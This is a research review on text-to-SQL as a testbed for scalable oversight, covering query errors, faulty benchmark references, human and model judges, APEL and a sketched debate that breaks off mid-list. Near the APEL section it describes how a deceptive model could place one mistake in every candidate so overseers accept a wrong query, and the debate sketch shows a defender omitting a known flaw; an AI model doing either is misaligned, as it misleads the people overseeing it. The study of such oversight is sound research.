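Even a column that doesn't exist may not cause an error. Here is an attempt to list Ben's orders:

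```sql
SELECT id FROM orders
WHERE customer_id IN (SELECT customer_id FROM customers
                      WHERE name = 'Ben');
```

The column in the customers table is named id, not customer_id, so the inner query uses the customer_id column from orders. The condition then compares each order's customer_id with itself. In the original shop database, the query returns all three orders instead of one. Shen and colleagues found a model making the same kind of mistake with a bank's database.

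### How often models make these errors

Studies sort errors into different categories, so their figures are hard to compare. For *AskWise*, OpenAI's Codex labeled a sample of 100 queries that ran but didn't match the reference answers. It found differences in the output columns in 46 queries, the tables or joins in 28, the aggregation in 27, the filters in 19, and ranking or ties in 14. About a third of the queries had more than one label. Some differences were harmless. In one case, the model returned two columns in the order the question requested, but the reference query reversed them.

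*Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (2026) examined 174 queries for Oracle databases that ran but returned wrong results. An estimated 60–70% of them aggregated at the wrong level, for example by leaving out a GROUP BY column. Another 15–20% had faulty joins.

Shen and colleagues spent about 840 hours of labor classifying 4,602 wrong queries from systems built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Of the 2,620 errors they counted on the BIRD benchmark, only 92 were missing DISTINCTs, counts of the wrong thing or implicit type conversions. Wrong tables, columns and conditions were far more common, and 35% of the errors could not be classified because the query needed a complete rewrite.

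But the subtler errors may persist as models improve. When one system switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, its errors on BIRD fell from 786 to 448, but cases where it used = instead of IN rose from 15 to 22. These are small numbers from old models, so they are weak evidence of a trend.

Models can write wrong queries even when they don't have to interpret a question. Narasayya and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Leveraging Query Optimizers to Verify the Soundness of LLM-based Query Rewrites*, gave GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 existing SQL queries and asked for faster versions that return the same results. About 32% of the rewrites returned different results on the database used in the test.

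The researchers discarded those rewrites and kept more than 3,100 that matched, which implies that the models wrote about 4,500 in total. (*Few Rows Tell Them Apart* mistakenly gives 3,100 as the total.) About a third of the matching rewrites came from queries on four Microsoft customers' databases, and the rest from public benchmarks. The study doesn't report which errors caused the mismatches.

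The true error rate may be higher than 32%, because the researchers compared each pair's results on only one database. Narasayya and Chaudhuri adapted the optimizer in Microsoft's SQL Server to look for proofs of equivalence. An optimizer speeds up queries by applying rules that never change their results, so two queries are equivalent if the rules can turn both into the same form. The adapted optimizer proved 37% of the rewrites with matching results correct, but couldn't determine whether the others were. The prover QED couldn't verify any of the rewrites of customers' queries.

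### What a judge misses and what a few rows reveal

*NL2SQL-BUGs* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could recognize wrong queries by reading them. Six models were given 2,018 queries, about half of them wrong, each with its question and schema, but couldn't run anything. They judged 75% of the queries correctly on average, when guessing would have scored about 50%.

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the same accuracy, 76.8%, but GPT-4o approved 15% of the wrong queries while Gemini approved 33%. GPT-4o was no more accurate overall because it rejected more of the correct queries.

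*DataTrace* (2026) found that the models were much worse at identifying what was wrong with a query than at detecting that something was wrong. None of them identified the error when a query used the wrong type of join. The best model identified 7% of the errors involving DISTINCT, and no model identified more than 14% of the missing conditions that a question only implies, such as a check for NULL. Newer models may do better, but a weak judge in an oversight experiment could easily have the same difficulty.

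Looking for suspicious results doesn't help much either. Shen and colleagues asked a model to rewrite any query that failed to run, returned nothing or returned a NULL. This repaired 75 of 690 wrong queries and broke 4 correct ones. Asking the model to review every query repaired 140 but broke 47. Checking for empty results would catch the NOT IN error, which returns nobody, but would miss the fan-out error, which returns 250, a plausible total.

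But a judge who sees the two orders and three payments can add 100 and 50 and conclude that 250 is wrong, even without knowing SQL. Small databases may help models as well. In *LLM-SQL-Solver*, Zhao, Lim and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 recognized all five of their inequivalent query pairs when told to work through a simple database first, and three when just asked for a counterexample.

Fan-out and NULL errors are therefore good for testing whether a critic can show a judge a flaw the judge would have missed. An experimenter can start with a database on which the wrong query returns the right answer, then let the critic propose a few rows that make it fail. Planting only one error in each query may make the critic's task harder than it would be in practice. In *Why, Where, How* (2026), only 20% of 549 wrong queries from Liu and colleagues' collection contained a single error, and a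 critic can get a query rejected by demonstrating any one of its errors.

But the critic's rows have to be possible. If the schema requires every order to have a customer, nobody can enter the passer-by's order, and NOT IN is safe. If it allows only one payment per order, the join can't inflate the total. A judge can settle these disputes by checking the schema. But if the schema allows installments and the shop has never accepted them, only someone who knows the shop can say whether the error matters. Similarly, when the rows reveal a tie or a customer without orders, the judge still has to decide which result the asker wanted.

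## How often are the reference answers themselves wrong?

An experimenter who uses a text-to-SQL benchmark scores the judge against the benchmark's reference queries, many of which are wrong. When experts audited part of BIRD, one such benchmark, they found a fault in more than half of the examples, though the fault was sometimes in the question rather than the query.

### How the benchmarks grade answers

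Spider, released in 2018, originally graded a model's query by splitting it and the reference query into clauses and checking that the clauses matched. This official method rejects correct queries that are written differently from the reference, such as one that uses MAX where the reference sorts the rows and keeps the first. Zhong and colleagues tested the method on 21 systems and found that its false failure rate averaged 2.6% and reached 8.1% for one system. The official script also accidentally ignored join conditions.

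The BIRD text-to-SQL benchmark has 12,751 question-query pairs across 95 databases, according to *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*. Many questions come with a hint, called external knowledge or evidence, that explains a term or a code in the data. BIRD grades by execution match. The grader runs the submitted query and the reference query on BIRD's own copy of the database and passes the answer if every row in either result also appears in the other. This comparison ignores row order and duplicates, so a query that lists each row twice because of join fan-out still passes.

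Spider 2.0 is a harder successor to Spider, built from business databases that often have more than 1,000 columns. In *Spider 2.0*, XLANG Lab tells participants in the main settings to submit result tables instead of queries. A result table can't be run on a second database, so nobody can tell from the submission alone whether a wrong query returned the right table by luck.

### More databases, same reference

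Zhong and colleagues wanted to avoid running every answer on all 1,000 of their random databases. They kept a database only if a reference query and an edited version of it returned different results there, and only if the databases already chosen had failed to distinguish the two. This left an average of 42 databases per question. About 6.5% of the systems' answers passed on Spider's original database but failed on this smaller set. On the hardest questions the average was 11%, and for one system it was 17.6%.

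A larger test suite makes it more certain that an answer agrees with the reference query, but it can't show that the reference query is right. One reference query in Spider selects cities with a population `BETWEEN 160000 AND 90000`. No number is both at least 160,000 and at most 90,000, so it returns nothing on any database. A model would fail if it put the limits in the right order, but pass every test if it copied the mistake. A prover could even certify that the copy was equivalent to the reference, although both would be wrong.

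Random databases can also be unrealistic. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a column in a database of basketball results records whether team A won. Checking that column should give the same result as checking whether A scored more points, but a random database may contain a game that A won with the lower score. One remedy is to state such rules explicitly, and *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics* (2026) notes that a later version of SpotIt lets users add them to its search for counterexamples.

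### What SpotIt found

SpotIt, which Klopfenstein and colleagues presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, replaces BIRD's fixed database with a search for counterexamples. They collected ten leading systems' answers to the 1,533 questions in BIRD's development set, which researchers use for their own tests. For each answer that passed execution match, they used an extended version of the bounded refuter VeriEQL to search for a database, with up to five rows per table, on which the answer and the reference query gave different results. They confirmed each counterexample by running both queries on it, then used it to test the other systems' answers to the same question.

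| System | Execution match | Rank | After the search | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSC-SQL, 32B | 71.32% | 1 | 57.82% | 4 |
| GenaSQL-2 | 70.53% | 2 | 59.13% | 1 |
| Alpha-SQL | 69.36% | 3 | 55.02% | 6 |
| GenaSQL-1 | 69.23% | 4 | 59.00% | 2 |
| CSC-SQL, 7B | 69.17% | 5 | 57.95% | 3 |
| RSL-SQL | 67.67% | 6 | 55.80% | 5 |

The other four systems kept their ranks. Scores fell by 10.2 to 14.3 percentage points, and the leading system lost 207 passing answers. The search may have missed further differences, because the tool couldn't handle about 5% of that system's passing answers and still counted them as correct.

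Klopfenstein and colleagues inspected a random 50 of the leading system's 207 disagreements with the reference answers. They attributed 26% to the system's mistakes and 10% to ambiguous questions, leaving 64% for faulty reference queries. If that sample is typical, the system's mistakes account for about 54 of the 207 disagreements, or 3.5 points of its 13.5-point fall.

Faulty references were even more common where the systems agreed with each other. On 36 questions, all ten systems had passed execution match with queries that the search then showed to differ from the reference. The reference was faulty in 31 of these cases, the question was ambiguous in three, and the systems were wrong in two.

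The question about the youngest patient with an abnormal protein level shows how a small slip can survive on a fixed database. The normal readings are "-" and "+-", and the reference query tries to exclude them with this condition:

```sql
WHERE T2.rnp != '-' OR '+-'
```

The database treats the text after OR as a separate condition instead of comparing the reading with "+-". Text of this kind counts as false, so the full condition excludes only "-". On BIRD's database, the reference query and the leading system's query both return a birthday of August 28, 1989. But on a database with one patient, whose reading is "+-", the reference query returns that patient's birthday, while the system's query correctly returns nothing.

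The question about men with Behçet's disease is ambiguous, and a single patient with two examinations is enough to make a query that counts examinations and one that counts patients return different counts.

The paper's appendix has further cases. One question asks which country's gas station had the first paying customer on a certain day, but the reference query sorts the latest time first and so finds the last customer. Another asks for the club members studying environmental engineering, where "member" could mean anyone in the club or only those whose recorded position is "Member" rather than another position such as president.

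### How common the faults are

SpotIt examined only answers that had passed. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, checked the benchmark examples themselves. An AI agent built on OpenAI's o3 ran test queries on each database and reported possible faults. Two of the researchers then independently assessed each report, and the team looked for similar faults elsewhere in the same databases. They found faults in 263 of 498 examples (52.8%) from Mini-Dev, a subset of BIRD's development set, and in 76 of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow examples with public reference queries (62.8%). Researchers working with APEL, a system for labeling queries without reading SQL, corrected 61 of 240 answers from the original Spider.

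More than half of the faulty BIRD examples involved a misunderstanding of the data or schema. For instance, several questions are about schools, but their reference queries also include school districts. The annotators had labeled the column that distinguishes the two as "unuseful".

An error rate of 52.8% doesn't mean that 52.8% of the reference queries give the wrong answer, because the figure includes ambiguous questions and misleading hints. The researchers released two corrected versions of Mini-Dev, and Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ReViSQL*, list the number of changes in each:

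| What they corrected | Full correction | Queries only |
|---|---|---|
| Reference queries | 132 (26.5%) | 80 (16.1%) |
| Questions | 88 (17.7%) | 0 |
| Hints | 97 (19.4%) | 0 |

About 16% of the references in the old Mini-Dev were wrong if each question and hint is taken as written. The higher figure for the full correction also counts queries that had to change because the question or hint did. For an oversight experiment, 16% is a reasonable starting estimate of faulty references, but a judge would also have to deal with the unclear questions and false hints.

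Jin and Zhu also checked 100 randomly chosen development examples, corrected the 48 in which they found faults, and ran 16 systems on all 100 before and after the corrections. One system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81%, and from seventh place to a tie for first. The original leader fell to seventh. The rankings before and after correction were only weakly correlated (0.32, where 1 would mean the same order). With 100 questions, chance could easily move a system by a few places, but it is unlikely to explain a gain of 19 points.

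After the corrections, an average of 16.4 answers per system changed from wrong to right and 8.0 changed from right to wrong. Some of these changes reflect new answers to reworded questions, so the counts don't directly measure the error rate of the labels.

### Later corrections and current scores

BIRD's developers have revised the data several times. A cleanup in September 2023 raised GPT-4's score on the development set from 46.35% to 49.15% without any change to the model. The developers reported making "significant updates" to Mini-Dev in July 2025. In November 2025 they released a new development set with clearer questions, more accurate hints and corrected queries (BIRD, 2025). SpotIt and the audit by Jin and Zhu both used earlier versions, so the error rates they found may overstate those in the new one. Spider 2.0's developers also updated their reference queries in October 2025,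 after releasing the version that Jin and Zhu audited.

The best scores are now well above those in the SpotIt study. The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin* reports 80.04% on BIRD for Google's system in 2026, and Thinking Machines' *Putting Task Expertise into RL* later put the top score at 82%. On the Mini-Dev version with corrected queries, the model described there scored 91.37% with one attempt and 92.97% when it took the most common result from 16 attempts. The top score on Spider 2.0-Snow had reached 90.31% by May 2026.

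Developers often compare these scores with the 92.96% that data engineers and database students scored on BIRD. That figure is hard to reconcile with the audits. If 16% of the references are wrong, people who answer every question correctly should score about 84%, unless the faults often don't change the result on BIRD's database. The people tested may have shared the annotators' habits, or the part of BIRD they worked on may have had fewer errors. Either way, 92.96% is a doubtful measure of how often skilled people answer correctly.

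### What random label errors do to an experiment

Suppose a judge approves or rejects a model's answers, and the experimenter uses the reference queries to label each answer right or wrong. Let *a* be the judge's true accuracy and *e* the share of labels that are wrong. If the errors are random, the judge agrees with the label either when both are right or when both are wrong:

measured score = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

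This can be rewritten as e + a(1 − 2e), so the difference between two oversight protocols shrinks by the factor 1 − 2e. Here is what happens when the judge's true accuracy is 90% under one protocol and 80% under another:

| Wrong labels | Better protocol | Worse protocol | Difference | Answers needed per protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 80% | 10 points | 200 |
| 10% | 82% | 74% | 8 points | 420 |
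| 16% | 77.2% | 70.4% | 6.8 points | 650 |
| 25% | 70% | 65% | 5 points | 1,370 |

The last column gives roughly how many answers an experiment needs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, if each protocol gets different questions. The experiment has to be about twice as large if 10% of labels are wrong, and about seven times as large if 25% are wrong.

Random errors don't change which protocol looks better, and an experimenter who knows *e* can correct for them. True accuracy is (measured score − e) / (1 − 2e), so a score of 82% with 10% of labels wrong implies an accuracy of 90%. A perfect judge would score only 90% on those labels, so a judge who scores higher has either been lucky or made some of the same mistakes as the annotators.

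### When the model is right and the reference is wrong

Errors in reference queries aren't random, because the label depends on how the model's answer compares with the reference. If the model is right and the reference is wrong, the experimenter usually marks the model's answer as incorrect, and a judge who was rightly persuaded to accept it loses a point.

One of SpotIt's examples shows how this might happen. A question asks about the female patient with the highest uric acid level in the normal range. The hint defines that range as above 6.50, when it should be 6.50 or below, and the reference query repeats the mistake. The leading system's query used the correct range instead of the hint's. In a debate, a model could explain the error to the judge, perhaps by citing a medical reference. A judge who checked the claim and approved the system's query would be right, but the experiment would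 record a false acceptance.

This problem gets worse as models improve. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and 10% of the reference queries are wrong, spread evenly over the questions. The experimenter would label 90 correct answers as wrong, along with the 100 wrong answers (assuming none of them matches a faulty reference). A perfect judge would accept the 90 correct answers, so it would appear to have a false acceptance rate of 47% (90 of 190). If the model answered 970 questions correctly, the apparent rate would be 76%.

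Label errors of this kind can even reverse the result of an experiment. In this invented example, a judge assesses 100 answers with and without a debate, and 20 of the answers are right but labeled wrong:

| | Without debate | With debate |
|---|---|---|
| Judge is right on the 80 correctly labeled answers | 64 | 68 |
| Judge is right on the 20 mislabeled answers | 10 | 18 |
| True accuracy | 74% | 86% |
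| Measured score | 74% | 70% |

Debate improves the judge's accuracy by 12 points, but the measured score falls by 4, because the judge is marked wrong whenever it gets a mislabeled answer right. If a fraction e of the answers are mislabeled, the measured gain is (1 − e) times the gain on correctly labeled answers, minus e times the gain on mislabeled ones, which here is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 40 = −4 points. A large gain on the mislabeled answers is plausible, since annotators tend to make mistakes on details such as boundary values and duplicates, and a debater can demonstrate these mistakes with a few rows.

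A model can also make the same mistake as the annotator. In Jin and Zhu's experiment, SFT CodeS-15B received credit on two questions because it and the annotator had both left DISTINCT out of a count. If a critic had pointed this out and the judge had rejected the query, the experiment would have penalized both. Models trained on the benchmark are especially likely to share its mistakes. Zhu and colleagues found that BIRD's training queries often omit DISTINCT in counts, and they attribute 23% of the failures they saw in testing to models that had learned to do the same.

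A wrong reference answer can also reverse the debaters' roles in a debate experiment. The experimenter tells one model to defend the reference answer and counts that model as honest, even though it is defending a mistake. A protocol that is better at exposing mistakes will therefore score worse on these questions.

### Correcting the references

The most direct remedy is to use expert-corrected examples. The fully corrected Mini-Dev suits most oversight experiments better than the version with only the queries corrected, because that version keeps the ambiguous questions and false hints. Zhu and colleagues have also released 2,462 examples from BIRD's training set, each manually corrected over two to four rounds. Training on them instead of the originals raised a model's accuracy by 8.2 to 13.9%.

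Correcting a reference query doesn't help if the corrected and faulty queries return the same result on the test database. Jin and Zhu therefore added rows to the database for six of the 100 examples they checked, including a lap time of over ten minutes that exposes queries that sort times as text. Experimenters can do this for any reference by using a bounded refuter, which searches small databases for one where two queries return different results, and adding the counterexamples it finds. Thinking Machines used one such tool, VeriEQL, in a trial training run and found that 32.8% of the answers rewarded for matching the reference's output weren't equivalent to the reference.

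AI auditors make corrections cheaper, but it is unclear how many errors they miss. The agent that Jin and Zhu built cost $0.44 per BIRD example and found 86% of the errors that an earlier team of experts had reported. In the audit of BIRD's training set that Thinking Machines describes, the AI auditor caught only 24.5% of the errors that humans flagged. An AI auditor also tends to miss the errors that are hard for models to detect, and those are the errors for which an oversight experiment needs accurate labels.

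An experimenter with a limited budget could have experts review every answer on which the judge and the label disagree, plus a random sample of those on which they agree. Reviewing only the disagreements would miss the cases where the judge and the label are both wrong, and so overstate the judge's accuracy. The experts shouldn't know which protocol produced each verdict.

### Allowing for ambiguity

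When a question has several reasonable readings, experimenters can write a reference query for each and accept an answer that is equivalent to any of them. In 2020, Zhong and colleagues suggested collecting several references, and since July 2023 BIRD has accepted answers both with and without tied results. For the question about Behçet's disease, one reference would count examinations and the other would count patients. Experimenters should choose the accepted readings before they see the models' answers, or they may be tempted to find a reading that excuses a mistake.

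When two models debate a question and each defends a different reading, accepting both readings wouldn't work because neither model would be wrong. The experimenter could label such questions "ambiguous" and let the judge give that verdict too. This would test a useful skill, since an overseer who notices two readings can ask which one the user meant. Jin and Zhu found ambiguity in 78 of the 498 Mini-Dev examples. The experimenter should report "ambiguous" verdicts separately, because people may disagree about whether a question is ambiguous.

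### Writing the question from the query

Experimenters can avoid many faulty references by starting with a query and having a model or a person write a question that describes it. Developers have built large training sets this way, including SynSQL-2.5M, which contains 2.5 million examples. An experimenter could also choose queries from a class in which equivalence is decidable, or plant a known error such as join fan-out.

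The description can still be wrong. If the query counts orders but the question asks about customers, the experimenter has created the same kind of faulty example in reverse. To catch this, someone who hasn't seen the query could translate the question back into SQL, and a prover could compare the two queries.

The larger drawback is that questions written this way tend to be unnaturally clear. Zhu and colleagues argue that such datasets don't reflect the ambiguity of real questions. They note that a model trained on SynSQL-2.5M scored 66.6% on BIRD, 9.1 points below another company's model, though the two also differed in other ways. A judge who does well on synthetic questions may therefore do worse when the person asking has left out a detail. Experimenters could run the same protocols on synthetic questions, where they can trust the labels, and on a smaller set of human-written questions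 that experts have checked, to see whether the same protocol does better on both.

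## Can an overseer who cannot write SQL judge it?

People who can't write SQL can often judge a query if they see what it returns on a few rows of data. The main evidence comes from *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, in which Ruiqi Zhong, Charlie Snell, Dan Klein and Jason Eisner introduced a labeling system called APEL. They asked 11 university students with no SQL experience to work through 240 questions from the Spider benchmark. The students never saw a query, yet APEL used their answers to identify the right one 75% of the time, the same rate as the database experts who wrote Spider's reference queries. The researchers presented this method as a strategy for scalable oversight.

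### Choosing between outputs

For each question, APEL started with 4,000 guesses at the SQL query from Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. It discarded the queries that wouldn't run and grouped the rest by the results they returned on 1,000 random databases. It kept the 16 largest groups as candidates. The more often Codex had written a candidate, the higher its starting probability of being right.

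One question asks for the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. A wrong candidate lists the first names of all cat owners and all dog owners, and returns every name that appears on both lists. The mistake is hard to spot in the SQL, but not in a database like this:

| Student | Pet |
|---|---|
| Alice Jones | Dog |
| Alice Smith | Cat |

The wrong query returns Alice, and the right one returns nothing. APEL shows a participant the question, the database and up to six possible outputs, and the participant picks one or "none of the above". A participant doesn't need to know SQL to see that neither Alice has both pets, and therefore that the empty output is correct.

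### Updating the probabilities

Suppose there are only two candidates. Based on Codex's guesses, the wrong one, which matches names, has probability 0.6, and the right one, which matches students, has probability 0.4. APEL initially assumes that a participant answers correctly with probability 0.7 and otherwise picks an output at random. With two outputs, the participant therefore chooses the right one with probability 0.7 + 0.3/2 = 0.85 and the wrong one with probability 0.15.

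The participant answers that the query should return nothing. Following Bayes' theorem, APEL multiplies each candidate's probability by the chance that the participant would give this answer if that candidate were right, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

| Candidate | Before | Chance of this answer | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches names | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
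| Matches students | 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.79 |

A single answer has reversed Codex's ranking, but the participant might have made a mistake, so APEL doesn't eliminate the other candidate. If an answer about another database also favors the right candidate, that candidate's probability rises to about 0.96. APEL stops questioning a participant when a candidate's probability passes 0.9, or after three databases.

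### Finding a useful database

If every candidate returns the same output on a database, the participant's answer can't help identify the right one. APEL therefore looks for the database with the highest expected information gain, which is how much an answer should reduce uncertainty about the right candidate. It measures uncertainty as entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each candidate's probability. Entropy is zero when one candidate is certain and highest when all are equally likely.

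In the pet example, the entropy starts at 0.971 bits. The participant will answer "Alice" with probability 0.57, which would reduce the entropy to 0.485, or "nothing" with probability 0.43, which would reduce it to 0.740. The weighted average is 0.595, so the expected gain is 0.376 bits.

The database also must be small enough to understand. APEL generates many large random databases, keeps the most informative one and repeatedly deletes 5% of its rows. If a deletion loses information, APEL tries up to 20 random deletions and keeps the best. It runs the whole search three times and chooses the most informative database with no more than 30 rows. Random values can confuse people, for example by placing the United States in Asia, so APEL copies values from Spider's databases where possible.

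With a simulated participant who always chose the output of Spider's reference query, APEL selected the right query 91% of the time, compared with 72% for Codex alone. It showed an average of 10 rows per question. With Spider's own databases, which averaged 33,295 rows, it reached 86%.

### How the participants did

The real participants watched a 12-minute video and then spent one to two hours on each set of 30 questions. On average, about 2.5 people saw each question, and the databases had eight rows.

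| Percentage of queries correct | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extra hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex alone | 78 | 65 | 43 | 36 | 59 |
| APEL with participants | 83 | 80 | 73 | 47 | 75 |
| Spider's experts | 93 | 78 | 63 | 50 | 75 |
| Right query among the candidates | 91 | 91 | 92 | 69 | 88 |

The participants helped most on hard questions, raising accuracy by 30 percentage points. Individually, they chose the right output only 72% of the time, so APEL combined their answers and gave less weight to people it estimated to be unreliable, based on how often each person agreed with the others and with Codex.

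The comparison with the experts may make APEL look better than it is, because two of the researchers used APEL themselves to decide which queries were right. They corrected 61 of Spider's 240 answers, but any mistake that APEL's small databases didn't reveal would have remained in their answer key. However, they kept Spider's answer whenever a question was ambiguous, and Spider's lead developer endorsed the corrections.

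The experts' mistakes included these four types:

| What the expert overlooked | Question | Problem with the query |
|---|---|---|
| What a column describes | Which recording company was founded first? | It uses the years in which orchestras were founded |
| Other possible values | How many countries are republics? | It misses any listed as "Federal Republic" |
| Rows without a match | How many concerts has each singer given? | It leaves out singers with none |
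| Ties | Who is the youngest person? | It returns one person even if several share the lowest age |

An expert reading the query for concerts could easily forget singers who have never performed. A participant who sees such a singer in the table only has to notice that an output omits the singer. The database doesn't contain the answer to the recording company question. APEL has no option for that, but one participant reported the problem in a comment.

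### Where APEL would fail

APEL can only choose among the candidates, and for 12% of the questions none was right. Participants could answer "none of the above", but they couldn't supply a better query. Spider's questions are also fairly simple, and APEL already struggled with the hardest of them. Some required tedious arithmetic, such as averaging eight nine-digit numbers. Others were ambiguous, such as how many friends Kyle has when there are two students called Kyle.

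Codex's errors were also not deliberate. A deceptive model could put the same mistake in all 16 candidates to get people to accept a wrong query. The candidates would then agree on the databases that expose the mistake, so APEL would have no basis for showing those databases to anyone. APEL therefore works best when a model's candidates disagree, which is reasonable to expect when errors are accidental but not when they are deliberate.

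### Language models as judges

In many oversight experiments, the judge is a weaker language model, which can at least read SQL. In 2023, Zhao and colleagues observed that GPT models tended to wrongly call two queries equivalent when they looked alike. GPT-4, for example, failed to notice that one query removed duplicates with DISTINCT while the other kept them with UNION ALL. But the study had only five inequivalent pairs, and GPT-3.5 made the opposite mistake on 43% of the equivalent pairs, even with the better of two prompts.

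Singh and Bedathur (2024), in *Can the Rookies Cut the Tough Cookie?*, measured the bias on a larger set, with 385 equivalent and 189 inequivalent pairs based on Spider. With a simple prompt, the models identified these proportions correctly:

| Model | Equivalent pairs | Inequivalent pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Code Llama-13B | 100% | 0.5% |
| Gemini Pro | 98% | 3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 95% | 15% |
| GPT-4 | 87% | 67% |

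Gemini Pro was right about 67% of all query pairs, but a judge that always answered "equivalent" would have scored the same. GPT-4 did much better, though on students' answers to a university assignment it recognized only 46% of the inequivalent queries.

Newer judges still approve wrong answers in other domains. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges of mathematics and general reasoning, and such approvals made up 60–65% of the errors made by the best three.

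But some models are biased in the other direction. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (Liu, Wu and Fang, 2026) examines a judge based on GPT-4o-mini that a company was using to check queries. In a sample of 234 queries, most of which the judge had flagged, it had rejected 77% of the correct ones. In many cases, it rejected a query because the first rows of the result included grades such as E and z. It treated only A to D as valid, although nothing in the question excluded other grades.

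Hiding the result rows reduced these false rejections from 77% to 7%, but raised false acceptances from 14% to 60%. Stronger models did much better. On a random sample of 200 queries, Qwen3.6-27B and Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with human experts almost perfectly, with Cohen's kappas of 0.94 and 0.93. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.)

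Combining judges can help if each is competent. In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) formed juries of up to six open models that accepted a query only if every member approved it. Small juries of strong models accepted fewer wrong queries and still accepted many correct ones, although the choice of members mattered. But Liu, Wu and Fang found that adding GPT-4o-mini to a stronger judge made the verdicts worse. The stronger judge was right in 142 of the 154 cases where the two disagreed. Experimenters therefore can't assume that combining several weak overseers will produce reliable judgments.

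Judges may also apply a different standard from the oracle. In *Taming SQL Complexity*, Zeng, Ma and colleagues (2025) distinguish strict equivalence from "weak" equivalence. Two queries are weakly equivalent if they are likely to give the same results on the databases people use. They argue that in some business settings, rejecting a useful query is worse than accepting one with a minor flaw. An equivalence checker applies the strict standard, so experimenters need to tell the judge which standard to use.

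### Translating the query back and testing it on invented data

In practice, the judge has no reference query. Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*, compared three ways for a language model to check a query without one:

- **Direct critique.** The model reads the question, schema and query, and says whether the query is correct.
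- **Round-trip critique.** The model translates the query back into a question without seeing the original. In a separate call, it rates how closely the two questions match, from 1 to 5, and accepts the query if the rating is at least 4.
- **Synthetic execution.** The model invents an answer to the question and a tiny database on which that answer would be right. A program runs the query on this database and accepts it if the results match.

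Gemini 2.5 Pro did all the checking. The wrong queries were real mistakes by a leading text-to-SQL system, which makes them harder to detect than random changes to correct queries.

| Check | Wrong queries accepted | Right queries rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Direct critique | 77.5% | 6.2% |
| Round-trip critique | 65.8% | 15.8% |
| Synthetic execution | 59.5% | 16.9% |
| Round-trip and synthetic execution | 40.2% | 30.5% |
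| All three | 36.4% | 32.6% |

In the last two rows, a query had to pass every check listed. Requiring all three checks cut false acceptances by more than half, but it also meant rejecting about a third of the correct queries.

The combinations show which checks catch different mistakes. If direct critique and round-trip critique made errors independently, 51% of the wrong queries would pass both (0.775 × 0.658). In fact, 60% did, so the two methods often missed the same mistakes. For direct critique and synthetic execution, the expected and actual figures were both 46%. This result and the participants' results with APEL suggest that running a query on concrete data catches many errors a model misses when reading it.

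Faulty reference queries distort these rates. After manually checking a sample, Alrashed and colleagues estimated that synthetic execution actually accepts about 41% of wrong queries and rejects only about 4% of right ones. Errors sometimes come from its invented data, as when the model recorded missing heights as −1 and made an average wrong. The data also doesn't reliably include NULLs or boundary values. APEL has an advantage here because it compares candidate queries and chooses rows on which they differ, while synthetic execution generates rows without a comparison to show which ones matter.

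### A judge and a challenger

*ROSE* (Pei, Hou and colleagues, 2026) divides the task between two language models. The first, called the "SQL Prover", judges a query from the question and the database, without seeing the reference query. If it approves a query whose results differ from the reference's, the second model, called the "Adversarial Refuter", looks at the reference query and decides whether to overturn the approval. If the results match, ROSE skips the Prover and asks the Refuter whether the match is a coincidence. Despite the Prover's name, both models give opinions and neither produces a proof.

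The challenger can conclude that the reference query is wrong or that the question is ambiguous. This is useful because so many reference queries are faulty.

Pei and colleagues tested ROSE on 585 queries that two experts had independently judged the same way. With OpenAI's o3 in both roles, ROSE matched the experts on 92% of the queries, compared with 85% for the judge alone and 56% for execution match. Agreement may be lower on everyday queries, because the researchers left out queries on which the experts disagreed.

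For the 322 queries from BIRD, they also tried withholding the reference query from the challenger:

| Method, using o3 | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 85.7% | 0.67 |
| Judge and challenger, without the reference | 86.3% | 0.71 |
| Judge and challenger, with the reference | 91.0% | 0.81 |

Most of the improvement came from the reference query and little from the challenge itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed a similar pattern. This limits what ROSE can show about oversight, since someone supervising a model on a new question has no reference query to give the challenger. The same model also played both roles, so ROSE doesn't test whether a strong critic can help a weaker judge.

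In its remaining errors on the BIRD queries, ROSE rejected 26 queries that the experts had accepted and approved three that they had rejected. About half of these disagreements concerned queries that gave the right answer on the current database but could fail on another. One was supposed to count bank accounts with running contracts, but it counted an account once for each of its loans. The experts accepted it because no account in the database had more than one such loan, but an equivalence checker would have rejected it, as ROSE did.

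### Debate and weak-to-strong training on SQL

No published study appears to have tested debate on SQL, with models arguing for and against an answer before a weaker judge. Some text-to-SQL systems use similar terms for other methods. In *BAPPA* (2025), several models discuss a query and a "judge" combines their suggestions into the final version. *JudgeSQL* (2025) trains a model to choose the better of two queries. The judge in *RubikSQL-HB* (2026) can query the database to test a disputed assumption, and it may choose a minority answer. These systems are designed to write better SQL, not to test whether a weaker judge can resist a misleading argument. It is less certain that nobody has tried weak-to-strong training on SQL.

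### How a debate over the fan-out query might run

Researchers could run a SQL debate with existing tools. Suppose the shop's manager asks for the total value of all orders with at least one payment, and a model answers with the join that counts an order once for each payment. The judge can't write SQL. The debate might go like this:

1. The experimenter gives the model's query and the reference query to a bounded refuter, which finds a counterexample, and records the hidden label "incorrect".
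2. The judge sees the question, a plain description of the tables and the query's result on the shop's current database, which is 95 and happens to be right.
3. The model defending the query explains that the join removes unpaid orders and that the query then adds up the totals. It doesn't mention orders with two payments.
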